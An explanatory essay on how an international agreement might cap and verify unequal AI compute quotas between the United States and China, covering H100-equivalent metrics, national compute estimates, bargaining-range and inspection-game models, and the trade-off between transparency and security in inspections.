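# Verification, secrecy and unequal AI compute quotas between rival states

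## What is a compute quota, and what does it mean to verify one?

A compute quota is the maximum amount of computing power that an international agreement would allow a state to hold or use for artificial intelligence. No such agreement exists, and there is no public sign that the United States and China are negotiating one. The idea resembles older limits on missiles and warships, in which each rival accepts a ceiling because it would rather restrain the other than race without end. It also shares their main difficulty, which is that a ceiling is worth little to a state that cannot tell whether its rival respects it. The ceilings would probably be unequal because the United States has several times as much AI computing power as China. The two governments would therefore have to agree on a ratio as well as a way to check it.

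Compute, or computing power, can mean either the processing capacity of a stock of specialised AI chips, measured in operations per second, or the total amount of calculation done with them.

### Why limit chips, and what exactly to limit

Building an advanced AI system requires algorithms, data, skilled people and compute. A spy can carry off an algorithm on a memory stick, but chips are physical objects that a few companies make at great expense, and developers need enormous numbers of them, along with buildings and electricity. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that the number could reach the millions by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large installations, extrapolated from past growth that the leading machine in 2030 would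 have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

Compute is not the same as capability. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), writes that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, but that its AI models are only six to nine months ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the compute gap is more important because, as AI systems improve, more chips will mean more automated researchers, parallel experiments and AI workers for the economy or the military. If Parrack is right, the compute ratio will matter more in future than the present gap between models suggests.

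A treaty could limit compute in at least three ways:

- **A cap on chips held** limits a state's total stock.
- **A cap on cluster size** limits how many chips anyone may link together to work on one task.
- **A cap on calculation per training run** limits the arithmetic that goes into producing one model.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak rate. The chips perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations per run would forbid the project, but the developer's state could own a million such chips and use them for many smaller projects. A limit of 5,000 chips per cluster would stretch the project to roughly 200 days. A cap on the total number of chips a state holds would allow the project if the cap were above 10,000, but the chips would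 be unavailable for other work while it ran.

Each design also requires different evidence. To check a cap on training runs, a verifier has to know what the chips have been doing. To check a cap on cluster size, the verifier has to know how operators have connected the chips. To check a cap on chips held, the verifier needs a national total that includes chips in small, unremarkable data centres. Unequal quotas raise this last problem most directly, because a ratio between two states is most naturally a ratio of total holdings.

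The treaty would also have to say whose compute counts. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, assigns each chip to the company that owns it, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the great majority of theirs from cloud companies. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent compute abroad. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Singapore from an American cloud company, the chips are located in Singapore, owned by an American company and used by a Chinese one. A quota could count chips by location, owner or user, and the totals would differ.

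### From quotas to a ratio

Chips vary widely in computing power, so a quota needs a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent. To calculate it, Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

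Suppose an agreement gives one state, the leader, a quota of 10 million H100-equivalents and the other, the follower, a quota of 2 million. The nominal ratio, the one written in the agreement, is 5 to 1. If the follower secretly holds another 500,000, the two states actually have 10 million and 2.5 million, and the effective ratio is 4 to 1. If the leader instead hides an extra 2 million, the effective ratio is 6 to 1.

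States would have good reason to dispute the choice of unit. Peak arithmetic leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which strongly affect how well a chip runs a trained model. Nvidia's H200 has considerably more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. Two states could keep exactly to a 5 to 1 ratio in H100-equivalents while the ratio of useful work shifted towards whichever had the better memory and networking.

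Rapid growth in computing power also makes a fixed ceiling hard to set. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A ceiling at today's holdings would constrain both sides almost at once, while one with generous headroom might have no effect for a year and then restrict both severely. Negotiators could instead fix the ratio between the quotas and let both rise, but then they would have to agree on the size of each increase.

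The leader wants a high ratio. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) give the American reasons in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*: more compute supports more domestic research, more customers for American AI products and more government influence over how the technology develops. They suggest that Washington regulate its chip exports to keep an advantage of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants exports to stop whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1. Both proposals concern export licences, which Washington can grant or refuse alone, so they show what some Americans want to keep, not what they would accept in a treaty. A leader that limits itself also wants the follower to be bound. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, a September 2026 commentary from the American Enterprise Institute,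 a Washington think tank, makes "reciprocal Chinese restraint" the condition of any American slowdown.

The follower's aims are harder to document because all these numbers come from Americans, but some aims can be inferred from its position. It wants a lower ratio and enough total compute to build advanced systems at all. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A follower with a quota of 2 million could match that one company if it pooled all its compute, but a follower with 500,000 could not, however little compute the leader held.

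The follower must also consider where the ratio would go without an agreement. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If Beijing believed that forecast, a guaranteed 8 to 1 might look attractive, but if Washington believed it too, it might see little reason to offer that ratio. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to no agreement, and for a compute quota it is quite possibly empty.

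### Two tasks of verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping to an agreement. For a cap on chips held, it involves checking that declared sites match their declarations and checking that no undeclared sites exist. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

Suppose the follower, whose quota is 2 million H100-equivalents, declares twenty data centres of 100,000 each. Inspectors could confirm those figures by visiting all twenty and counting the chips, but they would not learn whether there was a twenty-first data centre in a converted warehouse. An analyst might find the warehouse in satellite images, but could not tell from them whether the declared buildings hold 100,000 H100-equivalents each or 150,000.

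States have three main sources of evidence. A declaration is a state's own account of what it has and where, which others can test. Unilateral monitoring means watching a rival without its cooperation, through satellites, intercepted communications, spies and public records. The term in arms control treaties for the lawful part of this is "national technical means". An on-site inspection is a visit to a facility by foreign or international inspectors, with the host's consent.

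Civilian researchers already practise a modest form of unilateral monitoring. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. The group used satellite images, company disclosures, what it knows about the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips, and a model that infers power use from cooling equipment. It did not need access to the site, but it also did not count the chips directly.

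Inspectors inside the building could count the chips and read their serial numbers. But the host normally consents to visits at sites it has declared, so routine inspections mainly check those. They help with undeclared sites only if the agreement also lets inspectors visit places they suspect. Because chips are easier to move than missile silos, a count is valid only for the day of the visit unless seals, cameras or serial numbers tie the chips to the site.

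### How much compute each side has

All the published figures for national compute are estimates. The ones below do not count quite the same thing.

| Source | Date | United States to China | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | 75% and 15% of the total, or 5 to 1 | Performance of the AI supercomputers in one dataset |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | April 2026 | Between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 | Each country's stock of chips, weighted by their effectiveness |
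| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 72% and about 10% of the total, or about 7 to 1 | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | 9 to 1 | Overall compute advantage |
| Hoover Institution | November 2026 | About 7 to 1 | Compute capacity |

Epoch AI's October figure is the most useful of these because it is recent, rests on customs records and includes China's own chip production. The method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable part. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) gives further results from the same research in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. In the first half of 2026 the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 per cent, so the gap is widening. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of their performance, because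 it relies more on weaker chips. China would therefore use up its allowance much faster under a quota that counted chips than under one measured in H100-equivalents.

Smuggling could account for much of the spread between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1. Epoch AI's ownership database leaves out smuggled chips. In a separate April 2026 report, the group estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. If the median corresponds to a ratio of 10 to 1 and everything else is unchanged, the low estimate would raise the ratio to about 12 to 1 and the high estimate would lower it to about 7 to 1. Even the high estimate leaves out compute that Chinese customers rent abroad. Epoch AI points out that American export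 controls generally permit such rentals.

Analysts also disagree about Chinese production. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on AI computing systems up to July 2025, advised readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is patchy and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

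A fair estimate of the American lead in late 2026 is between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1, and the best-documented figure is at the bottom of that range. The 5 to 1 figure from April 2025 covers only the machines in one dataset. The reliability of such estimates is a separate question, but the lead is visible even at single sites. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre.

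### Where diplomacy stands

AI came up at all three meetings between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026. Their Beijing summit in May produced an AI dialogue. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name that reflects Trump's preferred term for AI. Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though the fact sheet does not define an incident. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, says that China's one-page statement gave few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

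Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less authoritative source, reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

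None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute, an exchange of data about chips or a right to inspect anything. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is a rule about how armed forces use AI, so verifying it would require quite different evidence than verifying a count of chips. American officials have also been wary of anything that resembles international control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and in Shenzhen Trump opposed global AI regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

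Meanwhile Washington restricts China's compute unilaterally. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened its controls on advanced chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved.

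## How does possible hidden compute change the ratio a state will accept?

A treaty would fix the nominal ratio, but each government would care more about the effective ratio, which includes any compute the other side has hidden. The more compute a state thinks its rival could hide, the more favourable the written terms must be before it will sign. This is true of both states, so doubt raises the lowest leader-to-follower ratio the leader will accept and lowers the highest ratio the follower will accept, and with enough doubt there is no ratio that both will accept.

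### A simple model of the bargaining range

The following example uses invented numbers. Let Q<sub>L</sub> and Q<sub>F</sub> be the quotas of the leader and the follower, in units of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and let h<sub>L</sub> and h<sub>F</sub> be the most compute each could hide. The leader insists on an effective ratio of at least r<sub>min</sub>, and the follower will tolerate at most r<sub>max</sub>. Each state intends to keep to its own quota and assumes the other will hide as much as it can.

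The leader compares its own quota with everything the follower might have, so Q<sub>L</sub> must be at least r<sub>min</sub>(Q<sub>F</sub> + h<sub>F</sub>). The follower compares everything the leader might have with its own quota, so Q<sub>L</sub> + h<sub>L</sub> must be no more than r<sub>max</sub>Q<sub>F</sub>. Together the two conditions give the bargaining range:

r<sub>min</sub>(Q<sub>F</sub> + h<sub>F</sub>) ≤ Q<sub>L</sub> ≤ r<sub>max</sub>Q<sub>F</sub> − h<sub>L</sub>

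Suppose the follower's quota is 20 units (2 million H100-equivalents), the leader needs a ratio of at least 3 to 1, and the follower accepts at most 5 to 1.

| Follower could hide | Leader could hide | Smallest quota the leader accepts for itself | Largest quota the follower allows the leader | Possible nominal ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 3 to 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 75 | 80 | 3.75 to 4 |
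| 8 | 20 | 84 | 80 | None |

The deal can fail even if neither state cheats. With quotas of 80 and 20 and full compliance, the effective ratio would be 4 to 1, which both states would accept. The leader refuses in the last case because it cannot rule out that the other state has 28, which would make the ratio about 2.9 to 1. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, make a related point about arms races in general. They argue that rivals with some preferences would not race if fully informed, but may race when their information is imperfect.

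### Whose hidden compute matters more?

A deal exists in this model whenever (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>)Q<sub>F</sub> is at least r<sub>min</sub>h<sub>F</sub> + h<sub>L</sub>. The left side is the room for agreement if neither state can hide compute, which is 40 units in the example. Each unit the follower could hide reduces that room by three units, because the leader wants three units for every one the follower has. Each unit the leader could hide reduces it by only one, because the follower can offset that unit by cutting the leader's quota by one.

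The difference grows at higher ratios. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives low and high estimates of the compute smuggled into China that are about 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart. A leader that insisted on a ratio of 8 to 1 and had to allow for that whole gap would want roughly 10.5 million more H100-equivalents in its own quota. The smugglers were evading American export controls, not a treaty, so the figure gives only a sense of scale.

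However, a larger state can probably hide more. Suppose that the follower could hide extra compute equal to a fraction a of its quota, and the leader a fraction b of its own. The nominal ratio must then lie between r<sub>min</sub>(1 + a) and r<sub>max</sub>/(1 + b), so a deal is possible only if (1 + a)(1 + b) is no more than r<sub>max</sub>/r<sub>min</sub>. A given percentage now has the same effect on whether a deal is possible, whichever state could hide it. If each could hide 25 per cent, both could accept ratios from 3.75 to 4, as in the second row of the table. If each could hide 30 per cent, no ratio would be acceptable to both.

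How a state would cheat determines which version is closer to the truth. A secret stockpile bought before the treaty has a fixed size, whatever the quotas are, but diversion from declared data centres would probably grow with the number of chips in them.

If the hidden amounts are fixed, generous quotas are easier to agree on than strict ones. In the case with no deal, raising the follower's quota from 20 to 30 would allow any leader's quota between 114 and 130. Halving the follower's quota to 10 would rule out the deal in the second row, because the leader would demand at least 45 and the follower would allow at most 30. States that want deep cuts therefore need better verification than states that only want to stop further growth. If the hidden amounts are proportional to the quotas, the scale of the agreement makes no difference.

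### From the worst case to the odds of detection

Worst-case planning ignores the possibility that a state could hide compute but would not dare to. Researchers have studied this since the early 1960s using inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector and a party that has a reason to break the rules. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the field from studies of a nuclear test ban, through the accounting of nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to later agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

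Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out the basic version. Compared with complying, a state that cheats gains d if it escapes detection and loses b if the inspector catches it. It will comply if the probability of detection is greater than d/(b + d). This threshold is 50 per cent when the gain and the penalty are equal, 10 per cent when the penalty is nine times the gain, and 90 per cent when the gain is nine times the penalty.

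The leader therefore only has to allow for the most compute that the follower would find worth hiding, rather than the most it could hide, and the inequality should use that number. Suppose that each unit of hidden compute is worth one point to the follower while it stays hidden and nothing once the leader finds it, and that larger stocks are easier to find.

| Compute hidden | Chance of detection | Follower's expected payoff if the penalty is 10 | Follower's expected payoff if the penalty is 2 |
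|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| 5 | 40% | −1.0 | +2.2 |
| 8 | 75% | −5.5 | +0.5 |

With a penalty of 10, the follower gains by hiding 2 units but loses by hiding 5 or 8. If the leader trusts this calculation, it needs only 66 units, and any quota from 66 to 80 would work. With a penalty of 2, the follower does best by hiding 5 units, and the range narrows to 75–80. Monitoring is the same in both cases, so a credible punishment can partly make up for weak detection.

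Such a calculation must use the probability of detecting the easiest way to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a verification system is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is, because a rational cheat will look for that part. If inspectors would catch extra chips in a declared data centre 95 per cent of the time but would find a secret data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the calculation should use 30 per cent.

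In another model that Avenhaus presents, the gain from a violation grows until the inspector discovers it, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find it. That inspection alone is enough to deter a state if the penalty exceeds a full year's gain. Otherwise, the inspector also needs to make earlier visits, even if they are less reliable. A hidden data centre produces useful work for as long as it runs, so this model probably suits compute better than one with a one-off gain.

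### Where the penalty comes from

No court can fine the United States or China for cheating, so the most plausible penalty is that the other side leaves the agreement and resumes the race, perhaps with sanctions or sabotage as well. RAND's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* considers how likely a state is to cheat despite the risk of detection if it does not fear consequences that outweigh its gains. Work on AI agreements has focused more on detection than on penalties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement methods, acknowledges that it does not specify what response would deter violations, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

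The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a condition for an agreement that relies entirely on unilateral monitoring. In their model, a state that arms secretly pays a cost k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Let G be what the state gains from success, compared with what it would get once the agreement had collapsed. Let S be the total value that the two states preserve by avoiding an arms race or a war, and let δ, a number just below 1, discount the future. The agreement can work if

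δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

A state will comply if the largest reward its rival can offer, multiplied by the chance that cheating will lose it, is at least as large as the temptation to cheat. A secret programme that succeeds also ends the reward, because the new weapons become known. Suppose a programme has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, a gain of 50 if it succeeds and a cost of 1. If the maximum reward (the preserved value) is 10, the rival has to detect about a third of attempts to deter cheating. If it is 20, the rival has to detect only about 11 per cent.

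This suggests that the ratio in a compute quota affects whether a state complies as well as whether it accepts. A follower that only slightly prefers the quota to no agreement loses little if the agreement collapses, so the threat of collapse will hardly deter it from cheating. A leader that bargains for the highest possible ratio therefore weakens the penalty it relies on.

The economist Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan models a pause in which a leader and a follower stop improving their most capable systems but continue safety research. In the main example, each state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from an open race. A state that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if the rival catches it in time. Cheating therefore risks losing 1.5 for the chance to gain 0.7, and a 32 per cent probability of timely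 detection is enough to deter it.

A 32 per cent chance of detection may not reassure a leader, since a follower that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of success. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, but neither state in the example would pay for even twice the minimum. Because the governments could not count on catching a violation, they would have to rely on the rival's incentive to comply. A government that does not trust that incentive would still have to plan for the worst case.

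In the model, the amount of monitoring needed also depends on the balance of compute. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower instead had as much research compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could then begin at the monitoring cost in the main example, but halving that cost would make one possible.

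A ratio closer to equality therefore gives the leader less time to respond to cheating. But a more lopsided balance gives the follower less to gain from restraint and more reason to break out. When Gan raises the leader's expected share of control in an open race from 50 to 60 per cent, the agreement remains viable for only about 3 months instead of 19. A negotiator seeking the ratio that is easiest to enforce would have to weigh both effects, and the best choice may lie between the ends of the bargaining range. Gan says that the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the estimated durations.

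### Errors and false accusations

A verifier can also accuse a state that has complied. Suppose analysts estimate the compute at a declared site with an error of about 20 per cent. If their government protests whenever the estimate is 10 per cent above the declaration, it will catch more violations and make more false accusations than if it waits for a difference of 30 per cent.

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) considers a treaty that limits the power of nuclear tests, under which the inspecting state must choose the seismic reading at which it will challenge its partner. A lower threshold catches more violations, but it also leads to more false accusations, which reduce the benefit of compliance. In the inspection game, if the gain from undetected cheating and the penalty for being caught are both 1, a state complies when the chance of detection is above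 50 per cent. If an innocent state also faces a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm that costs it 0.5, the chance of detection must be above 55 per cent. Accusing the rival more readily can therefore make cheating more attractive, unless it also catches enough additional violations.

Weissenberger adds uncertainty about the rival's intentions. The rival may be determined to cheat, willing to comply without any threat, or open to deterrence. If the inspecting state is confident enough that the rival wants to comply, it may do best not to verify at all. In the quota example, suppose the leader sees an 80 per cent chance that the follower would hide 2 units and a 20 per cent chance that it would hide 8 regardless of the penalty. A leader willing to plan for the average of 3.2 hidden units would accept a quota of about 70. A leader that wanted protection against 8 hidden units would still demand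 84, which is more than the follower will allow.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* explains how better monitoring can make an alarm less conclusive. Greater accuracy makes an alarm more believable, but a reliable system also deters violations, which raises the share of alarms that are false. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is cheating, and a poor system detects 60 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of compliant states. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is 75 per cent. Suppose instead that a better system detects 80 per cent of violations, wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant states, and deters so well that the chance of cheating before any alarm is only 5 per cent. After an alarm, the chance is now about 30 per cent. The second system is clearly better, but a government that left the treaty after every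 alarm would usually be punishing a compliant rival.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, also finds that, paradoxically, states will use verification technology less often when it is better. This may be because a state that needs a 40 per cent overall chance of detection has to check at every opportunity with a method that works 40 per cent of the time, but at only half of them with one that works 80 per cent of the time. Infrequent inspections are therefore poor evidence that an agreement has weak verification.

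An inspector that expects compliance may be tempted to skip inspections that can only produce false alarms, and a rival that foresees this has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can prevent this by announcing its inspection policy in advance, provided the rival believes it. Kilgour (1994), in *The Use of Costless Inspection in Enforcement*, asks when an enforcement agency should collect evidence that costs nothing but may be wrong, and how the agency should use it.

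### When the compute ratio is the wrong measure

So far the two governments have cared only about the ratio of compute, but compute matters to them for what they can do with it. There is good reason to use compute as a rough measure of that. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) recounts how researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and elsewhere found that the performance of AI models varies regularly with their size and the data and compute that went into them. But it objects to the inference that because compute limits advanced research, compute also indicates the risk that someone will use AI as a weapon.

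Capability may also grow more slowly than compute. Gan assumes that a state with four times the research compute makes progress only twice as fast at the same level of capability. A leader would then need a compute ratio of 4 to 1 to move twice as fast as the follower, and 9 to 1 to move three times as fast. The inequality still holds with the larger number as r<sub>min</sub>, but at 9 to 1 the leader needs nine more units of quota for each unit the follower might hide. Diminishing returns therefore increase the compute the leader needs to offset a given hidden stock, even though they make that stock less useful to the follower.

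Algorithms are a more serious difficulty because they can change the value of compute after the states have signed. If the follower learned to do twice as much with each chip while the leader made no progress, a 4 to 1 ratio would amount to 2 to 1 without any cheating. A quota would not necessarily prevent such advances. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that even a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in its catalogue. If both sides improved equally, 4 to 1 would still amount to 4 to 1, but each hidden chip could do more.

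A government may fear a particular capability more than an unfavourable ratio. Suppose the leader wants to stop the follower from building a system that needs 24 units of compute. A follower with a quota of 20 and 5 hidden units could build it whether the leader had 75 units or 750, so the leader would have to lower the follower's quota or improve detection. The compute required also falls over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, reproducing it tends to become cheaper as hardware, algorithms and general knowledge improve. If the requirement halved every year, a system that needs 40 units today would need only 5 after three years, and the 5 hidden units alone would be enough.

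The follower may also fear that the leader will reach a particular capability, whatever the compute ratio. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and a system that can automate almost all remote work. China threatens war because it fears that the United States will use the system to develop superintelligence, and the two governments agree on monitoring that falls mostly on the United States. The leader's hidden compute is the main danger here, although a unit of it counts for only a third as much in the ratio model as a unit of the follower's.

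A state could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and putting all its declared chips to forbidden uses. The quotas would then determine its starting position. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which discusses a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, considers the breakdown of a deal a larger and more underrated risk than covert projects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. By that standard, a ratio that looks safe against hidden compute might still be unstable if one state could expand its declared compute much faster than the other.

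Finally, states can change how much compute each could hide. Coe and Vaynman criticise earlier models, including those of Downs and Rocke, Kilgour and Wittman, for taking imperfect detection for granted. A state can usually make its cheating easier to detect by giving its rival more access, which would lower h<sub>F</sub> or h<sub>L</sub> and widen the bargaining range. A state with nothing to hide may still refuse, because this access can also reveal military weaknesses.

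## Why can inspection make an agreement harder to reach?

An inspector counting the chips in a data centre may also learn which military projects use the building, how guards protect it and where its power supply is weakest. Information that proves compliance can also help a rival attack or outcompete the inspected state, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

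### The model step by step

Their model describes a dispute between two states. One of them, called the host here, could arm itself and decides whether to admit inspectors. The other, the monitor, wants to know whether the host is arming. The game lasts for many periods, and each period follows the same order:

1. The monitor either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers to settle the dispute on certain terms. A conflict can be a war, but also air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up.
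2. The host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. A host that has accepted chooses whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once and gives the host more bargaining power from then on.
4. If the attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the host is open.

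Openness also affects how each state would fare in a conflict. Inspectors may include spies who recruit informants or pick out targets, and analysts can use a host's reports to infer information the host meant to leave out. A host that opens up therefore does no better in a conflict than if it had stayed closed, and the monitor does no worse.

Without a deal, the host stays closed and arms whenever it can. According to the paper's appendix, it stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arms programme, which both states already know about.

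The two states can escape this outcome in two ways. In a closed deal, the host promises not to arm and the monitor relies on unilateral monitoring. In an open deal, the host also cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or reporting what it has. A closed deal is possible under the condition that the previous section used to set the penalty for cheating:

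δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The reward that the deal's savings make possible (S), multiplied by the chance that cheating would lose it (the square bracket), must be at least as large as the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming (λG) minus its cost (k). The factor δ slightly discounts the future. This condition sets the lowest value of τ that will deter the host.

### A floor and a ceiling

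If unilateral monitoring falls below the floor, the host can raise τ by opening up. An open deal must still meet the condition above, but now each state also has another way to break it. The monitor can use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively. The host can expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal has to give each state at least as much as it would get by breaking out, which is possible only if

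W(τ) + [λN + (1 − λ)V − k/δ] ≤ T

W(τ) is the monitor's payoff from a conflict with a host that is open enough for a detection probability of τ. The term in square brackets is the host's expected payoff if it expels the inspectors and arms. It gets N if it succeeds and V, its value without a deal, if it fails. T is the total value the two states have to share. More intrusive inspections raise W(τ), and at some point no division of T will satisfy both states. That point is the ceiling on openness, and no deal exists if it lies below the floor.

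For example, suppose T is 100 and δ is 0.99. Without a deal, the monitor gets 60 and the host 30, and conflict destroys the other 10. A host that arms successfully gets 80. Each attempt to arm has a 10 per cent chance of success and reduces the host's payoff by 1, and unilateral monitoring detects 10 per cent of failures. By expelling the inspectors and arming, the host can expect about 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 − 1 = 34. The deal must give it at least that much, which leaves at most 66 for the monitor. If inspections would let the monitor get more than 66 from a conflict, the host can no longer trust it to keep the deal.

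| What every extra 10 percentage points of detection does to the outcome of a conflict | Floor | Ceiling | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | None | Yes |
| Shifts 1 point from host to monitor | 36% | 70% | Yes, between 36% and 70% |
| Shifts 3 points from host to monitor | 45% | 30% | No |

The floor also rises, because a monitor that could exploit the inspections has to keep more of the total, which leaves a smaller reward for the host.

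Coe and Vaynman find that if there is no trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. They call this result, which the first row illustrates, remarkably counterintuitive. Suppose the host could arm very fast and the monitor could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the monitor would know about cheating at once and respond just as slowly as it would without a deal. The deal would leave it no weaker, and both states would save the cost of arming. The monitoring never has to be perfect, because the host also values the deal.

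This result depends on the monitor being able to offer concessions in the wider dispute in return for compliance. A compute quota might be negotiated without such concessions. If the leader insisted on a compute ratio of at least 5 to 1 and the follower would accept at most 3 to 1, even perfect inspections would not produce an agreement unless one of them made concessions on Taiwan, tariffs or another issue.

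### Why inspections cost a closed state more

The amount of inspection needed to detect cheating depends largely on the capability that the agreement limits. Inspectors have to look harder for something that is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to a permitted product. The amount of inspection a state will accept depends on what else inspectors would find. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning the material into bombs. Producing the material is slow and happens in a few large plants. Bombs could be made at many military bases, and the work could pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need to see more places, and more sensitive ones.

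The same inspections can also harm two states to very different degrees. In one state, a free press reports on military and economic affairs, and civilian firms with no security role own the relevant sites. In the other, the government controls the press and the armed forces run the sites. Inspectors in the second state might discover the quality of its other weapons, the condition of its economy, corruption in the government or dissent in the army. The state cannot easily show inspectors the capability that the agreement limits without also exposing such secrets.

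A closed state has to accept more inspections than an open one, because its rival learns less from public sources and needs more access to reach the same level of confidence. The closed state also loses more from each inspection. According to Coe and Vaynman, Washington believed during the Cold War that its own openness put it at a disadvantage, so it favoured inspections while Moscow resisted them.

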